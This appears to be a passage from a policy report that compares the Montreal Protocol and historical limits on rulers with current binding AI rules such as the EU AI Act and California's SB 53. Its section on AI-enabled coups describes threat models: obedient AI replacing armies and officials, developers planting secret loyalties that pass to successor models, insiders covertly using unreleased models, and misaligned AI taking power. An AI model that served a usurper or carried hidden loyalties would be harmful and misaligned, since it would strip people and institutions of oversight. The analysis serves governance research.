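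Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole. People who think governments act only after a crisis point to that sequence. Those who think governments can act on foresight answer that, at the time of signing, nobody had proved what caused the hole and no doctor had traced an illness to it.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin scattering of it in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where stronger sunlight splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

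Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the exhaust from NASA rockets, worked out in 1973 that chlorine could do this. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere.

Over Antarctica, icy clouds form in the stratosphere during the dark winter, and reactions on their surfaces convert harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart. When the sun returns in spring, much of the ozone disappears within weeks. The models of the early 1980s left out these surface reactions, so they did not predict the ozone hole.

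### From a theory to a ban

| Date | Evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | None |
| 1978 | Theory and models, no measured loss | United States bans CFCs in most aerosol cans |
| March 1985 | Theory and models, no agreed measurement of loss | Vienna Convention: research and cooperation, no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | None |
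| September 1987 | Hole confirmed, cause disputed | Montreal Protocol: CFC use to fall by half from July 1998 |
| March 1988 | CFCs identified as the cause, smaller losses found over northern countries | None |
| June 1990 | Further confirmation of the losses | London: CFCs to end by 2000 in richer countries |
| November 1992 | Losses growing faster than expected | Copenhagen: deadline moved to 1996 |
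| October 2016 | First signs of recovery | Kigali: cuts to HFCs, substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

The aerosol bans are the clearest case of governments acting on theory alone. In 1977 the US Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance the agency could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, without requiring proof of harm. Canada, Sweden and Norway also banned most CFC sprays. These binding rules came before anyone had measured ozone loss, but they cost little because other propellants were cheap. Many Americans had already stopped buying the sprays. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator at Montreal, told the American Physical Society in 2001 that the market had collapsed before any regulation.

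Refrigeration and electronics were harder to change. The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 did not limit CFCs, but at the last moment the United States and its allies won a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks and aim for a binding protocol in 1987. European industry opposed the resolution, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on Benedick's 1991 book of the same name.

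Eight weeks later, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported measurements from the British station at Halley Bay showing that spring ozone there had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s.

### Did the hole make the treaty possible?

Popular histories usually credit the Montreal Protocol to the discovery of the ozone hole. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* describes efforts to regulate CFCs as gaining little traction until the discovery, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says it prompted the Protocol. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the limits and the trade rules for the United States, partly agreed, telling the oral-history archive ADST that the discovery was "one of the big events affecting the negotiations".

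In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Benedick (2005) instead calls the treaty "preventive action on a global scale" against dangers predicted by unproven theories. Thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in the industrial countries live. The models predicted no worldwide loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. He says most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

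Benedick had an interest in presenting his treaty as foresight, and he is not always reliable. He repeats the claim that US satellites missed the hole because their software discarded such low readings, which *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) disputes. But he is broadly right about the state of the science. An international assessment of March 1988, available from NOAA, describes the rival explanations that scientists had to test alongside the chlorine theory. Winds might have moved ozone-poor air over the pole, or solar activity might have produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. The assessment attributed the hole to CFCs and related chemicals, but it came out six months after the treaty was signed.

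By the summer of 1987, chlorine was the leading explanation for the Antarctic ozone hole. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed a chemical mechanism in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* in 1986, and in July 1987 a team from the State University of New York wrote that its observations left little doubt about chlorine's role. The decisive expedition was still flying instruments over Antarctica while diplomats finished the text of the Montreal Protocol, and its first results came out two weeks after they signed.

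The evidence for worldwide ozone losses was weaker. In June 1987 a NASA scientist reported that satellite measurements showed a 4 per cent loss over seven years. NASA and other bodies had brought together more than 100 scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, to check such findings, but the panel had not finished its work. Hoffman and Wells, in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* (1989), confirm that the negotiators did not take these preliminary findings into account.

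The Americans also deliberately kept the hole out of the formal argument, because if it turned out to have a natural cause, opponents could use that against the whole case for controls. The delegates still had it in mind. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) argues that NASA's coloured maps of the hole, which spread from late 1985, played a significant role in the outcome. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international ozone assessment, showed delegates pictures of it. One delegate compared the effect to a jury hearing a remark that the judge then strikes from the record.

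The timetable supports Benedick. Governments had set the 1987 target before the hole became public, and they met it. According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), the decision under which the conference met dates from 23 May 1985, a week after the British paper appeared, which is too soon for the paper to have caused it.

At Vienna, though, governments had only set a date for a conference and had failed to agree on any cut in production. Two years later, at Montreal, they agreed to halve it. Between the two meetings, they learned about the ozone hole and received a large international scientific assessment, and US industry dropped its opposition to controls. The main US industry lobby accepted international limits in September 1986, partly because it feared that Washington would otherwise regulate American companies alone.

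The ozone hole did not persuade every government to act. Britain, whose scientists had found it, still opposed strong controls and, according to Benedick, stopped funding their work in Antarctica. American chemical companies paid for it instead, because they wanted the question settled. According to a New Jersey Institute of Technology timeline, the United States proposed a 95 per cent cut when formal talks opened in December 1986, then retreated to 50 per cent in April 1987 under pressure from senior officials. Some opponents of strong controls within the Reagan administration suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the resulting ridicule helped persuade Reagan to back the controls.

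Most likely, governments began negotiating out of foresight, and the ozone hole made it harder for them to leave without agreeing on limits. No one can know how large a cut they would have accepted without the hole, and perhaps they would have settled for a freeze.

### A treaty designed to tighten

IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls the treaty's design "start and strengthen". The original text, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), first froze CFC use at its 1986 level, then required it to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The last cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

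The parties had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. If they could not reach consensus on a deeper cut to a listed chemical, two-thirds of those voting could impose it on everyone, provided they accounted for at least half of consumption. The new limit would normally take effect six months after official notice, without further ratification. Governments therefore agreed to a first limit they found acceptable, knowing that others might later outvote them on deeper cuts. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment.

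Trade rules dealt with countries that stayed out of the treaty. In Reinstein's example, such a country could keep making refrigerators with CFCs, which were cheaper than the substitutes, and undercut manufacturers in countries that had joined. Parties therefore had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later to restrict products containing them. The rules exempted countries that could show they were meeting the limits anyway. Reinstein recalls that the parties never had to use the restrictions, because every country eventually joined.

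Poorer countries needed a different incentive. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The 1987 treaty gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years to comply, along with a vague promise of technical help. The fund that many accounts credit for the treaty's success came only with the London amendment of 1990. It started with $160 million for three years, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined, and both soon did.

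The Option Space treats the ozone hole as a warning shot. It lists this fund among the solutions that were ready when the hole appeared, and argues that DuPont already had profitable alternatives to CFCs. Neither claim fits the dates. On 4 March 1988, almost six months after the Protocol was signed, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. The company reversed its position on 24 March, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. Even then, it hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

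DuPont was still better placed than its rivals. Reinstein says the British company ICI did not yet have substitutes, so the argument between Washington and Brussels was partly about whose companies would gain. The treaty also made substitutes worth developing, since every producer now knew the market for CFCs would shrink. AT&T, for example, soon announced a citrus-based fluid for cleaning circuit boards. If governments had waited for substitutes before agreeing to a treaty, companies might have taken longer to develop them.

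Compliance has been good. The Option Space reports a 98 per cent reduction in ozone-depleting chemicals since 1990, and according to ADST, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 level between 2050 and 2070. The parties have also extended the treaty, through the Kigali Amendment, to chemicals that mainly harm the climate. Chatham House cites the amendment as an agreement that negotiators had drafted years in advance.

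### A catastrophe and evidence of danger

A catastrophe is large-scale harm that has already happened, while evidence of danger is an observation that makes future harm believable. The ozone hole was evidence of danger, since people knew about it only from instruments and it had hurt few people, if any. It was also harder to dismiss than most near misses because it came back every spring and got worse.

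Governments accepted stricter limits on CFCs as the evidence improved. They restricted aerosol cans, which were easy to replace, on the basis of a theory. With industry's consent, they agreed to a 50 per cent cut in CFCs after a hole was found in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where almost no one lives, though its cause was still unknown. They agreed to end CFC production only after scientists had identified the cause and found ozone losses over North America and Europe.

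The Montreal Protocol is a serious problem for the strong form of the argument from history. It was binding, it took something valuable from powerful companies and countries, and they largely complied. Defenders can call the ozone hole a galvanizing catastrophe, but then a catastrophe needs no victims, and a laboratory measurement might count as one for AI. If the hole was not a catastrophe, the Protocol is a counterexample, though defenders could still hold a weaker version of premise 2, that rules that impose such losses need something people can observe.

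### What would be AI's ozone hole?

The AI counterpart would be a dangerous result that independent teams can reproduce and that gets worse with each generation of models. For example, testers in several countries might find that novices can complete the hard steps of making a pathogen with help from an AI system, when earlier systems gave them no help. To assess the risk from obedient AI, they might test whether a system would carry out a plan to falsify an election for whoever controls it. A positive result would show that a principal could use the system this way, but not that any principal intends to. CFCs, by contrast, destroyed ozone whatever DuPont intended.

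AI risk would also be harder to measure. Chemists could express the danger to the ozone layer as a percentage, and rival governments could check it with their own instruments. AI risk has no such unit, and Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. A company could therefore discover a danger as serious as the ozone hole and not disclose it.

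Atmospheric measurements also helped enforce the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, was declining in the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and researchers later traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. After the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, emissions fell. Similar monitoring could not detect a secret AI training run, because training leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

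The two industries are more alike in their number of producers, since a handful of companies made most CFCs and a handful now build the most capable AI. But anyone with suitable computers can run a copied model, whereas making CFCs from a copied recipe still requires a chemical plant. An AI treaty could borrow the Protocol's trade rules by denying advanced chips to countries that refuse to join, though that would put little pressure on a country that can make its own.

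The start-and-strengthen design could be useful for AI if the danger grows gradually. Governments might first require developers to report large training runs, for example, and later add stricter limits by majority vote. They had time to do this with CFCs because the ozone layer could still recover when the first review came in 1990. The design would fail if an AI system did irreversible harm before the first review.

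The comparison between CFCs and AI is weakest on substitutes. People wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could provide both without destroying ozone. A hospital that wants AI to read scans might likewise accept a safer system. A ruler who wants AI to monitor opponents and replace disloyal officials would not, because he wants the dangerous ability itself.

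## Limits on rulers, and what changes if AI lets a ruler keep power

Laws have taken away powers that rulers badly wanted to keep, such as raising taxes alone or staying in office for life. Limits on rulers are the closest precedent for limits on the principals of obedient AI. Most of the famous limits followed an abuse, and usually the ruler responsible had also lost a war, fled, resigned or died before the limit became law.

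### Two English kings

King John of England agreed to Magna Carta in June 1215, when rebel barons held London. They had not defeated him, and he asked the pope, his overlord, to release him from the charter. On 24 August, Innocent III declared it "null and void of all validity for ever", according to the British Library's *Shameful and Demeaning* (2015). The historian Nicholas Vincent writes in *Magna Carta* that nobody ever enforced the 1215 text as a legal instrument. The king refused to dismiss his foreign constables and mercenaries, while the barons kept London and seized Rochester Castle. John died in October 1216, with a French army in England. The government of his nine-year-old heir then issued a revised charter to win the barons back.

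Parliament limited royal power more durably in 1689, after James II had gone. UK Parliament's *1689 Bill of Rights* describes how seven parliamentarians appealed to James's daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. William landed with an army and James fled. A Declaration of Rights then listed 13 complaints against James and 13 limits on the Crown, which The National Archives says roughly matched the complaints. The monarch could no longer suspend laws, raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Parliament made the Declaration law later that year.

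CSAC (2024), a centre for constitutional history at the University of Wisconsin, describes William and Mary as having to agree to these terms to get the throne. UK Parliament says more loosely that they accepted the Crown along with the Bill. On both accounts, the limits restrained William, who had not abused English power, rather than James, who had. William gave up powers he had never held in return for a crown he wanted. That bargain is much easier to strike than one with a ruler who already has both the crown and the powers.

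### The United States, Germany and Japan

The American colonies had already beaten George III's armies when their delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787. The Constitution they wrote gave presidents four-year terms, left declarations of war to Congress and let Congress remove a president through impeachment.

The first ten amendments are a better candidate for limits adopted without prior abuse. Congress proposed them in September 1789, six months after the new federal government started work, and enough states had ratified them by December 1791. Among other things, they protect free speech and jury trial and forbid unreasonable searches. The new government had not yet abused anyone, but its critics feared that it would, and several states had asked for amendments when they ratified the Constitution. The critics also remembered the same kind of harm under British rule, when customs officers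 searched homes under general warrants. The protection was weak at first. In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government, and prosecutors used the law against opposition newspapers. The law lapsed in 1801, after the opposition had won an election.

After the Allies defeated Germany and Japan in 1945, both countries got new constitutions under occupation. General Douglas MacArthur's staff drafted the Japanese one in about a week in February 1946, and it left the emperor with no power to govern. The West German drafters had more freedom. Their Basic Law of 1949 responded to failures of the Weimar Republic, which Hitler had destroyed from inside. For example, parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor, and no majority, however large, can remove the protection of human dignity or the democratic character of the state by amendment.

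The American two-term limit had a gentler origin. It was only a custom when voters elected Franklin Roosevelt to a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944, so he broke no law. He died in April 1945. Republicans won control of Congress in 1946, and in 1947 Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment, which the states ratified in February 1951. It exempted Harry Truman, the sitting president. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, was the first president it barred from running again.

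In November 1973, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto. It requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe exit, unless Congress approves. Congress was responding to the undeclared war in Vietnam and the secret bombing of Cambodia, and the Watergate scandal made it easier to get the votes to override the veto. Less than three weeks before the override, Nixon had ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. His attorney general resigned rather than carry out the order, the deputy attorney general also refused, and the next official in line complied. Later presidents have often disputed the resolution or read it narrowly. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities".

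Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after Nixon had resigned and a Senate committee had revealed that the FBI bugged Martin Luther King Jr. and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected Americans' telegrams for decades. The act requires a special court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the court, and the public learned of it only because officials talked to reporters.

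### Why constitutions come out of crises

Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, studied how countries in Europe and North America wrote their constitutions. He concluded that they "almost always" wrote them after a crisis or other exceptional circumstance. He lists eight, including economic crisis, revolution, the collapse of a regime or fear of it, defeat in war and independence from a colonial power.

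Elster argues that people with different interests put off a settlement unless delay hurts them. He thinks constitutional reform failed in Canada after 1982 and in Poland after 1992 because nobody urgently needed it. He calls it a paradox that constitutions are meant for later generations and ought to be written calmly, but the will to write them tends to appear when people are frightened and armed groups are nearby.

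This is good support for premise 2, with some reservations. Elster's list covers much more than disasters, since it includes the founding of a new state. Because he starts from constitutions, he cannot say how many crises produced none. A crisis may also strengthen a ruler. Charles de Gaulle imposed the French constitution of 1958 under the threat of a military rebellion, and it made the presidency more powerful. Elster also admits that calling 1787 a crisis is controversial, because the American economy was prosperous. In his view, the crisis lay in a widespread belief that the country was badly governed, whether or not that belief was accurate. If a belief can be enough, a convincing warning might sometimes have the same effect as a disaster.

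One of the two exceptions he names is Sweden's constitution of 1974, which came out of two parliamentary commissions and almost two decades of work, in what he calls "entirely undramatic circumstances". It took away the king's remaining formal powers, but Swedish kings had not chosen governments against parliament's wishes for more than half a century. They had lost much more power in 1809, when officers deposed Gustav IV Adolf during a losing war with Russia and a new constitution followed.

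Canada is harder to explain with the argument from history. Its 1982 Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets courts strike down federal and provincial laws, and governments in power agreed to it even though no ruler had been overthrown. But they let legislatures override many of the rights for five years at a time, with renewals allowed. Quebec's government never agreed to the settlement.

| Limit | Abuse before it | What had happened to those responsible |
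|---|---|---|
| Magna Carta, 1215 | John's taxes and seizures | Nothing yet; John got it annulled |
| Magna Carta, reissued 1216 | The same | John had died |
| English Bill of Rights, 1689 | James II's rule without Parliament's consent | James had fled |
| US Constitution, in force 1789 | British rule | Britain had lost the war |
| First ten US amendments, 1791 | British rule; none by the new government | Britain had lost the war |
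| Japanese constitution, 1947 | Militarist government | Defeat and occupation |
| West German Basic Law, 1949 | Nazi dictatorship | Defeat and occupation |
| US two-term limit, 1951 | None in law; Roosevelt broke a custom | Roosevelt had died |
| US War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Undeclared and secret war | Nixon was in office but weakened |
| Swedish constitution, 1974 | None recent | Nobody had fallen |
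| US surveillance act, 1978 | Illegal surveillance under several presidents | Nixon had resigned; others had left office |
| Canadian Charter, 1982 | None that prompted it; wartime internment decades earlier | Nobody had fallen |

Magna Carta, in 1215, is the only limit in the table that a fairly strong ruler accepted for himself, and it failed within weeks. The table lists famous cases rather than a random sample, but the cases it omits fit the same pattern. The Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948, and no law restrains it because it has always been able to block one. China limited its president to two terms in 1982, six years after Mao Zedong died, and its legislature removed the limit in 2018 under Xi Jinping.

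Learning from a disaster therefore takes more than survivors. Some of them must have enough power to change the rules.

### What makes a ruler obey a constitution

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, collected data on every independent state from 1789 to 2006 and found 792 new constitutional systems, which lasted 17 years on average. About half of all replacements came into force within three years of a shift toward or away from democracy, so a change of regime is common but not necessary for replacing a constitution.

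In their statistical model, a coup multiplied the chance that a constitution would end in a given year by about 2.2, and defeat in war multiplied it by about 1.5. More than half of constitutions survived major shocks, however. The figures count replacements of any kind, including those that loosened limits on a ruler. Brazil's constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he annulled and replaced it in 1937. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela also oversaw new constitutions that let them stay in power longer.

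Constitutional change has been calmer in the West. Jones, a law lecturer at Liverpool, counts 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, with an average life of 43 years. None of the 25 countries he studied has written a new one this century. He did not count amendments, which the United States has used to adopt its later constitutional limits on presidents.

Making a constitution hard to amend can shorten its life. In the 2007 model, a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* (2024) finds something similar in Latin America, where replacement becomes more likely when politicians cannot adapt a constitution by amendment or through the courts. If a constitutional limit on how governments use AI were too rigid, a government might replace the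 whole constitution. But a ruler could remove a limit that is easy to amend, as presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia did when they used amendments to lift their own term limits.

Elkins and colleagues also explain why a ruler with an army would obey a written rule. Suppose a president cancels an election. If citizens and officials resist together, they win and are better off. If they all give in, they are somewhat worse off, and anyone who resists alone fares worst. Each person therefore waits to see what the others will do. A written rule helps because everyone can see at the same time that the president has broken it. A president who expects them to resist together will not try to cancel the election.

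Their example of a rule that has worked this way is Mexico's one-term limit for presidents, which came out of the revolution against Porfirio Díaz, who had dominated the country for more than three decades. The rule has held less consistently than they suggest, since Congress loosened it in the 1920s to let Álvaro Obregón return to the presidency. He won the 1928 election but was assassinated before he took office, and Congress later restored the strict ban.

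### How obedient AI could keep a ruler in place

In July 1789 Louis XVI moved troops close to Versailles, where a national assembly was beginning to write a constitution. Elster quotes the comte de Mirabeau's warning to the king that the soldiers might "forget that they are soldiers by contract" and remember that they were men. Days later Parisians and mutinous royal guardsmen stormed the Bastille, and the king agreed to send the troops away. A ruler who used an obedient AI system to control drones would not face this risk of mutiny from them.

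In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways AI could remove the need for other people's consent. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, has recently focused on the threat of people using AI to seize power, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him personally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls these loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies, and points out that the plotter could be a foreign enemy, someone at the company that built the systems, or the head of government, in a self-coup. The plotter would not have to replace every soldier first, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says AI could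 likewise let a regime watch its whole population without enlisting millions of willing functionaries.

Developers might also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the state but in fact serves one of them. If the system later helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Testers would have to find an instruction that the system had been designed to conceal.

A few people could also hold capabilities that nobody outside knows exist, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing this internal use, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model and gradually turn it to their own ends. It argues that such a group could act secretly and fast because governments lack oversight of internal use.

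The number of people a plot needs matters because each of them may refuse or talk. If, to use invented figures, each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent with 500 people and about 82 per cent with 20. Real plotters pick people they trust and tell most of the soldiers nothing until the last moment, which is how large coups have succeeded. But the illegal surveillance that led to the 1978 act, and the programme that later evaded it, both became public because somebody with access to the facts disclosed them.

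Rulers in the table lost power by dying, by losing a war, by being driven out, or through courts and legislatures. Obedient AI would probably weaken each of these limits. Automated police would make it harder to drive a ruler out. Courts and legislatures depend on officials to carry out their decisions, and machines that obey the ruler might replace those officials. The ruler would still die, but an AI system could keep enforcing his wishes on behalf of an heir, as human officials have done in North Korea.

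If all this happened, the misuse of AI by a government or company could be a galvanizing event that horrified the public, as in the argument from history, but left nobody able to legislate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the problem in terms of moral progress. Abolition and women's suffrage each required power to shift, whether through social movements, democratic procedure or revolution, and AI-enabled rule might resist all of them. If limits on this kind of harm were not adopted beforehand, they would probably never be adopted.

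### Whether anyone could still respond

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), however, warns that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims that it does has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson and his co-authors offer an explanation, but it holds only if AI has replaced people across enough of the army, police and civil service. An ordinary army could still stop a president who had a brilliant AI adviser. There would therefore be a period, of unknown length, in which AI is powerful enough to tempt a ruler to hold on to power but cannot yet prevent the ruler's removal.

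Attempts during that period might fail, and a failed attempt can quickly lead to a new limit. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Lawmakers got in and voted 190 to 0 to end it, while many of the soldiers avoided confronting them. Nobody died. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025. In July, seven months after the declaration, parliament passed a law barring troops from the building without the speaker's permission.

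South Korea's case suggests that a warning can lead to limits on rulers, but it is less encouraging about AI. The attempt failed partly because soldiers hesitated, and the limit was adopted only after the president was removed, as in most of the older cases. A future plotter could decide to wait until AI lets him act with fewer soldiers. Whether AI will produce clear warnings in time is a separate question, but a plot that involves few people and a secret capability is among the less likely sources of one.

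Other countries could also limit a usurper's power. Foreign armies have overthrown regimes that their own people could not overthrow, as in 1945, but that was before the atomic bomb had spread. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so no outside power could occupy either and rewrite its constitution. A rival state could still deny the usurper trade or chips, shelter opponents and keep building its own AI.

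How much a rival could do depends partly on whether the leader's advantage grows, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that it might. If two economies grow steadily at 3 per cent and one is a year ahead, it stays about 3 per cent larger. If growth keeps accelerating, the same one-year lead can become a much larger advantage. For example, both economies might follow a curve on which size is 100 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. When the follower has ten years left and the leader has nine, their sizes are 10 and 11.1. Eight years later they are 50 and 100. No economy could follow such a curve to its end, and nobody knows whether AI will put one on it for even a few years.

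The AI might not stay obedient. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human plotter would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because he would have to trust the systems and could not easily use people to check them. This risk gives a prudent dictator a reason to keep some humans in the chain of command, and those people could refuse his orders. It also makes a coup attempt more dangerous for everyone else, because misaligned AI could end up in power even if the plotter does not.

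No one has yet seized a government with AI in this way, so the scenario rests on reasoning about what AI could do and on how coups and constitutions worked when people carried out the orders. The historical evidence is fairly strong. No one has established whether AI could run an army and a civil service without the people who now staff them, and this would be hard to test safely.

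## Binding AI rules adopted so far

The EU, China, California and New York all enacted binding rules on AI before companies disclosed the serious incidents of July 2026, and no catastrophe forced them to. Historically, rulers have seldom accepted limits while they were strong. The strong form of the argument from this history is that binding AI rules cannot be adopted before a catastrophe, which is false if any binding rule counts. Its defenders can still question which powers the rules took away and who lost them.

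### The EU AI Act

The European Union began work on its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, dates the European Commission's first blueprint to February 2020 and its full draft to April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a compromise on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and the two sides signed the Act on 13 June 2024.

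The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet. It classes other uses as high-risk, including systems that screen job applicants, assess benefit claims or help the police. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records, test the systems and ensure humans can oversee them. The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

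A company that uses AI in a way the EU AI Act bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Chapter XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's penalty articles. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 per cent or €15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. Losing the European market would hurt any AI company, but this power is too new for anyone to know whether the Commission would use it against a leading developer.

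### What the EU postponed and what it added

The duties for high-risk systems in uses such as hiring and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

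The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards for compliance and the national bodies that check it were late, which made the burden heavier than legislators had expected. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* dates the member states' final approval to 29 June 2026, so the July incidents did not influence the decision.

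The same regulation added two bans. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems meant to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans also cover other systems that foreseeably produce such material if the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In the recitals, EU legislators justify the bans by citing the spread of "nudification" apps and an "urgent need" to prohibit them.

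The EU's Omnibus both postponed rules against harms that were mostly still to come and banned a harm that was already widespread, as the weak form predicts. But that harm, though serious for its victims, was nowhere near a catastrophe. The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement in places, for example by giving the Commission's AI Office sole oversight of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for companies that defy the office.

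### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, the human-rights body that also wrote the cloning protocol, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* called it the first legally binding international treaty on AI and reported that the 46 member states had worked on it for two years with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States.

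The Council of Europe's AI convention did not yet bind anyone by late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. The convention also has a waiting period of at least three months, so it could not have entered into force before February 2027 even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day.

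The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) comes closer than the AI Act to addressing a seizure of power. Each party must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. Each must also "assess the need for" a ban on uses it considers incompatible with democracy, but need not adopt one. The convention sets no fines. Parties set up their own oversight bodies and settle disputes by negotiation, and a party can leave with three to four months' notice. Each party also decides how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine prefers "other appropriate measures".

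### California, New York and Illinois

California came close to a much stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

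Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, written by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must not punish whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

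SB 53 also requires companies to summarize what they find when they assess the risks of using their models internally. These summaries could reduce the danger that a few insiders hold capabilities nobody outside knows about, but only if the insiders report honestly or an employee protected by the law speaks up.

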